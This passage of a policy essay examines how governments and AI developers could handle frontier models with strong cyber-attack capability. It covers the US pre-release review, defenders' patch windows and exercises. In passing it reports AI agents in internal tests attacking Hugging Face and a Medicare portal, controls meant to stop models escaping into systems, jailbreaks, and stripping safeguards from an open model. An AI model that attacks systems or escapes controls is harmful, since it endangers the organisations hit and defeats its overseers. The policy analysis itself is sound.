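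Officials also need to know in advance what they can order and whom it will affect. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June, defenders lost access along with everyone else. Hersman wants governments and companies to agree on access before a crisis. That could let chosen hospitals and cyber agencies keep using the models while the government and the company argued.

| Part of the procedure | A body that has it | A body that lacks it or has announced none |
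|---|---|---|
| Trigger tied to a measured capability | US pre-release review, using a classified cyber test | Japan's financial group, which meets as events require |
| Notice before release | US pre-release review, if the developer volunteers | Japan's financial group, whose published purpose does not mention it |
| Early access for defenders | US pre-release review and Project Glasswing | Singapore's FAIRS |
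| Contacts who answer at night | Unclear; Canada's financial resiliency group at least practises with its members | Services Australia, when OpenAI wrote in September |
| Powers agreed beforehand | CISA, over federal civilian agencies | Gold Eagle, which cannot give companies orders |
| Regular exercises | Canada's financial resiliency group | Singapore's FAIRS |

The six parts are scattered across these bodies. No body in the table is publicly known to have all six, though some may have private arrangements.

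### The American review before release

The US pre-release review comes closest to a procedure that works for any model. Trump's June order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

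The 30 days are therefore a maximum, and they come before a limited release rather than a public one. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total delay before public release can exceed 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, and describes the cut as a compromise with officials who opposed regulation. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rural hospital cannot tell whether it could qualify.

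Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta had yet to see the details on the day officials were to brief them. Both accounts could be right if the three companies had seen a draft but not the final text. The companies at that briefing on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

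Most of what is known about the final terms comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limits on which employees can use it. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, but the test that the June order requires measures only cyber capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model dangerous only in biology would trigger a review.

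*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, but that is a weak reason for withholding the rest. A small developer that was not briefed has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing how officials would protect its model.

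The review is legally voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new ones. But a developer that declined a review could reasonably expect the government to intervene in other ways. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The Commerce Department had suspended Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

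The clearest public example of the review in use is GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability. Altman stressed that the review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he called the process productive, though praise from the company under review is weak evidence that the review makes anyone safer. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received the model on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow. It is not public how long officials had Astra, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

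Even a thorough review would come too late for some agent incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in OpenAI's internal tests, and a developer may run such tests long before it plans a release.

The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September addresses this more directly. It commits the companies to embedding outside experts who can raise the alarm during development, although Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observed that companies had discovered virtually all the recent misbehaviour only after it happened. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from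 getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and if they work, an auditor might notice an escape before the victim does.

### How much time defenders have

Early notice helps only if defenders can make repairs before attackers get the same capability. The time available is roughly

*T = n + r + g*

where *n* is the government's notice period, *r* is the length of the restricted release to trusted partners, and *g* is the time open-weight models then take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind overall. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

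| Case | Notice (months) | Restricted release (months) | Open-weight lag (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, long restricted release, long lag | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Full review, one-week restricted release, short lag | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | About 5 |
| No review, immediate public release | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| An open-weight developer reaches the capability first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

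The two months in the first case roughly match the time Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview before Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5. The one-week release in the second case is an assumption.

The totals are probably too high. They count the open-weight lag from the closed model's public release, but makers of open-weight models keep working during a restricted release, so the lag may run from the day the first partners get the model. The restricted release would then add nothing, and the first total would fall from ten months to eight. The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot misuse the closed model. A successful jailbreak after public release could give them much of its ability months early, and thieves who copied the weights would not have to wait for an open-weight version.

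Other things could shorten the window. A rival could train an open-weight model on the closed model's answers. Criminals could get good enough results by connecting a weaker model to a program such as ARTEX, the attack tool used against the European Commission. The lag estimates describe a general pattern, so an open-weight model could catch up sooner on the one skill an attacker needs.

Not all defenders get the whole period either. Only the government is sure to have the model during the notice period, and the restricted release adds only the trusted partners. A town's water company is probably in neither group, so it has at most the last four to seven months. Its staff could use the public version then, though the safeguards might block some legitimate security work.

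Verizon found a median repair time of 43 days for 2025. At that rate, four months is enough for nearly three repairs in a row, but not for replacing old equipment that its maker no longer supports. The next model may also arrive before the work is finished. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners in June and began releasing Astra in September, so a company with four months to patch after GPT-5.6 would still have been patching when Astra appeared.

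Open-weight models have probably already matched Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. Counting a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, they should have done so between early August and early November. Tan expected at the time that open-source models would reach similar capabilities within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected capabilities like those of Fable 5 to be broadly available within the year. The lag is only an estimate, but operators would be wise to assume that attackers now have a model of this kind.

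### Exercises

Officials can test much of this before the next emergency. The best public example of joint work between government and companies is the pair of tabletop exercises behind the AI playbook that CISA published in January 2025, before Mythos. The exercises produced guidance on what companies should report, but it mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so it is only partly relevant to a model that attacks other software.

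In October, MeriTalk reported that the council of US federal security chiefs was preparing its second governmentwide tabletop exercise. Michael Duffy, the acting federal security chief, said he was "not waiting on something catastrophic" before making changes. The exercise should help agencies respond together, but he described no role for developers. The G7's planned exercises may include private banks. Hersman proposes a series of exercises for government and frontier developers, covering both a crisis and routine information sharing, to find gaps between organisations' responsibilities.

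In a useful exercise, organisers would time the response as well as discuss it. They could record how many hours the group took to reach someone at the developer who could stop the model, and how many hours passed before a small clinic received an instruction it could follow. Repeating the same exercise six months later would show whether either time had improved.

### A model that nobody can withdraw

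An open-weight release would be a hard scenario for all four designs. In this invented example, a foreign developer publishes a model on a Monday morning. By evening, independent testers have found that it can combine software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, and somebody has removed its safeguards. The developer deletes the original, but this doesn't affect the copies that thousands of people already have.

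The American review gives no warning of open models because its framework excludes them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models. Even if they do, a foreign developer could decline to take part because the review is voluntary.

A regulator's forum could do well on the first day, when it would call the banks together and each would produce its plan for suspending online services. None of these plans depends on the developer's help. The forum would have more trouble later, when every bank wanted the same supplier's engineers. It would also have no authority over a cloud company whose failure took half the banks offline.

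The release would help the clearinghouse in one way, because its engineers could download the model and run it on widely used open-source code that evening without negotiating access. A cyber agency in Singapore or Canada could do the same, and Washington could not suspend their copies. But attackers would be searching the same code, and they need only one flaw that works. If Gold Eagle had already used closed models to find and repair the worst flaws, its workload would be manageable. Otherwise, its analysts and volunteer maintainers would face a growing backlog of reports as the attacks began.

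Intelligence agencies could contribute information the other groups would lack, such as a report that a particular criminal gang was testing the model against hospitals. A fusion centre could turn this into an unclassified warning within hours. But it would receive no suspicious prompts from a model that people run on their own computers, and changing a classifier would not help because users could remove it.

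Legal duties would mostly help before or after the emergency. A law requiring safety testing before publication might have stopped a developer with offices in the country, but it would be hard to enforce against one without any. Fining the developer would not take the model out of circulation. Duties on operators would still help during the emergency. If hospitals had to report serious attacks within 24 hours, the cyber agency could see by Wednesday which systems attackers were entering and warn hospitals that had not yet been attacked.

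The organisers could then add a complication on Thursday, when a university finds that the model also gives correct advice on growing a dangerous virus. The bankers and software engineers would have little to offer, but biologists with security clearance at the fusion centre could judge whether the advice solves a problem holding back a known weapons programme. They could also ask DNA synthesis companies to check certain orders more carefully, a safeguard that would still work with the model available to everyone. The exercise would show whether anyone in the room knew how to contact those companies.
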